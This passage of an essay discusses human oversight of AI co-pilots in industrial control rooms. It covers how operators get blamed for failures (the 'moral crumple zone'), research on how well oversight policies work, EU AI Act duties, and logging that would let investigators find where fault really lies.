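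A company can reduce this pressure by stating in advance which conditions justify a shutdown and by accepting that most precautionary shutdowns will look unnecessary afterwards. It should likewise protect an operator who rejects the co-pilot's advice for a sound reason and turns out to be wrong.

### Who takes the blame

Critics fear that oversight duties give companies someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if that operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include Three Mile Island.

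In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system.

In a control room, the co-pilot's log could make the problem worse. An entry such as "02:14, recommendation accepted by operator" shows who pressed the button, but not that eleven other alarms were sounding, that the supporting reading was three screens away, or that the previous 300 recommendations had been correct.

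The Act places its duties on companies, not on the operators a plant employs. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must choose competent people and support them. If a company gave its overseer no training or no time, Articles 14 and 26 would help a court find the company at fault. Removing the operator's authority would not help, because the crew would have to live with the machine's mistakes without being able to correct them.

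The reply is a sound reading of the law, but it will protect few plant operators because most of their co-pilots will not be classed as high-risk. That protection also depends on investigators examining the company's role, as the President's Commission did after Three Mile Island.

Plants can make that kind of inquiry easier by logging everything the operator could see when accepting the advice, including the other alarms, the readings on the screen, the co-pilot's stated confidence and the time left before a trip. The log should also record the model version and the number of people on shift. Investigators could then replay the event in the simulator with other crews. If most crews accepted the same advice, the fault would lie mainly with the design, the training or the staffing, and disciplining one operator would leave the next crew just as likely to make the mistake.
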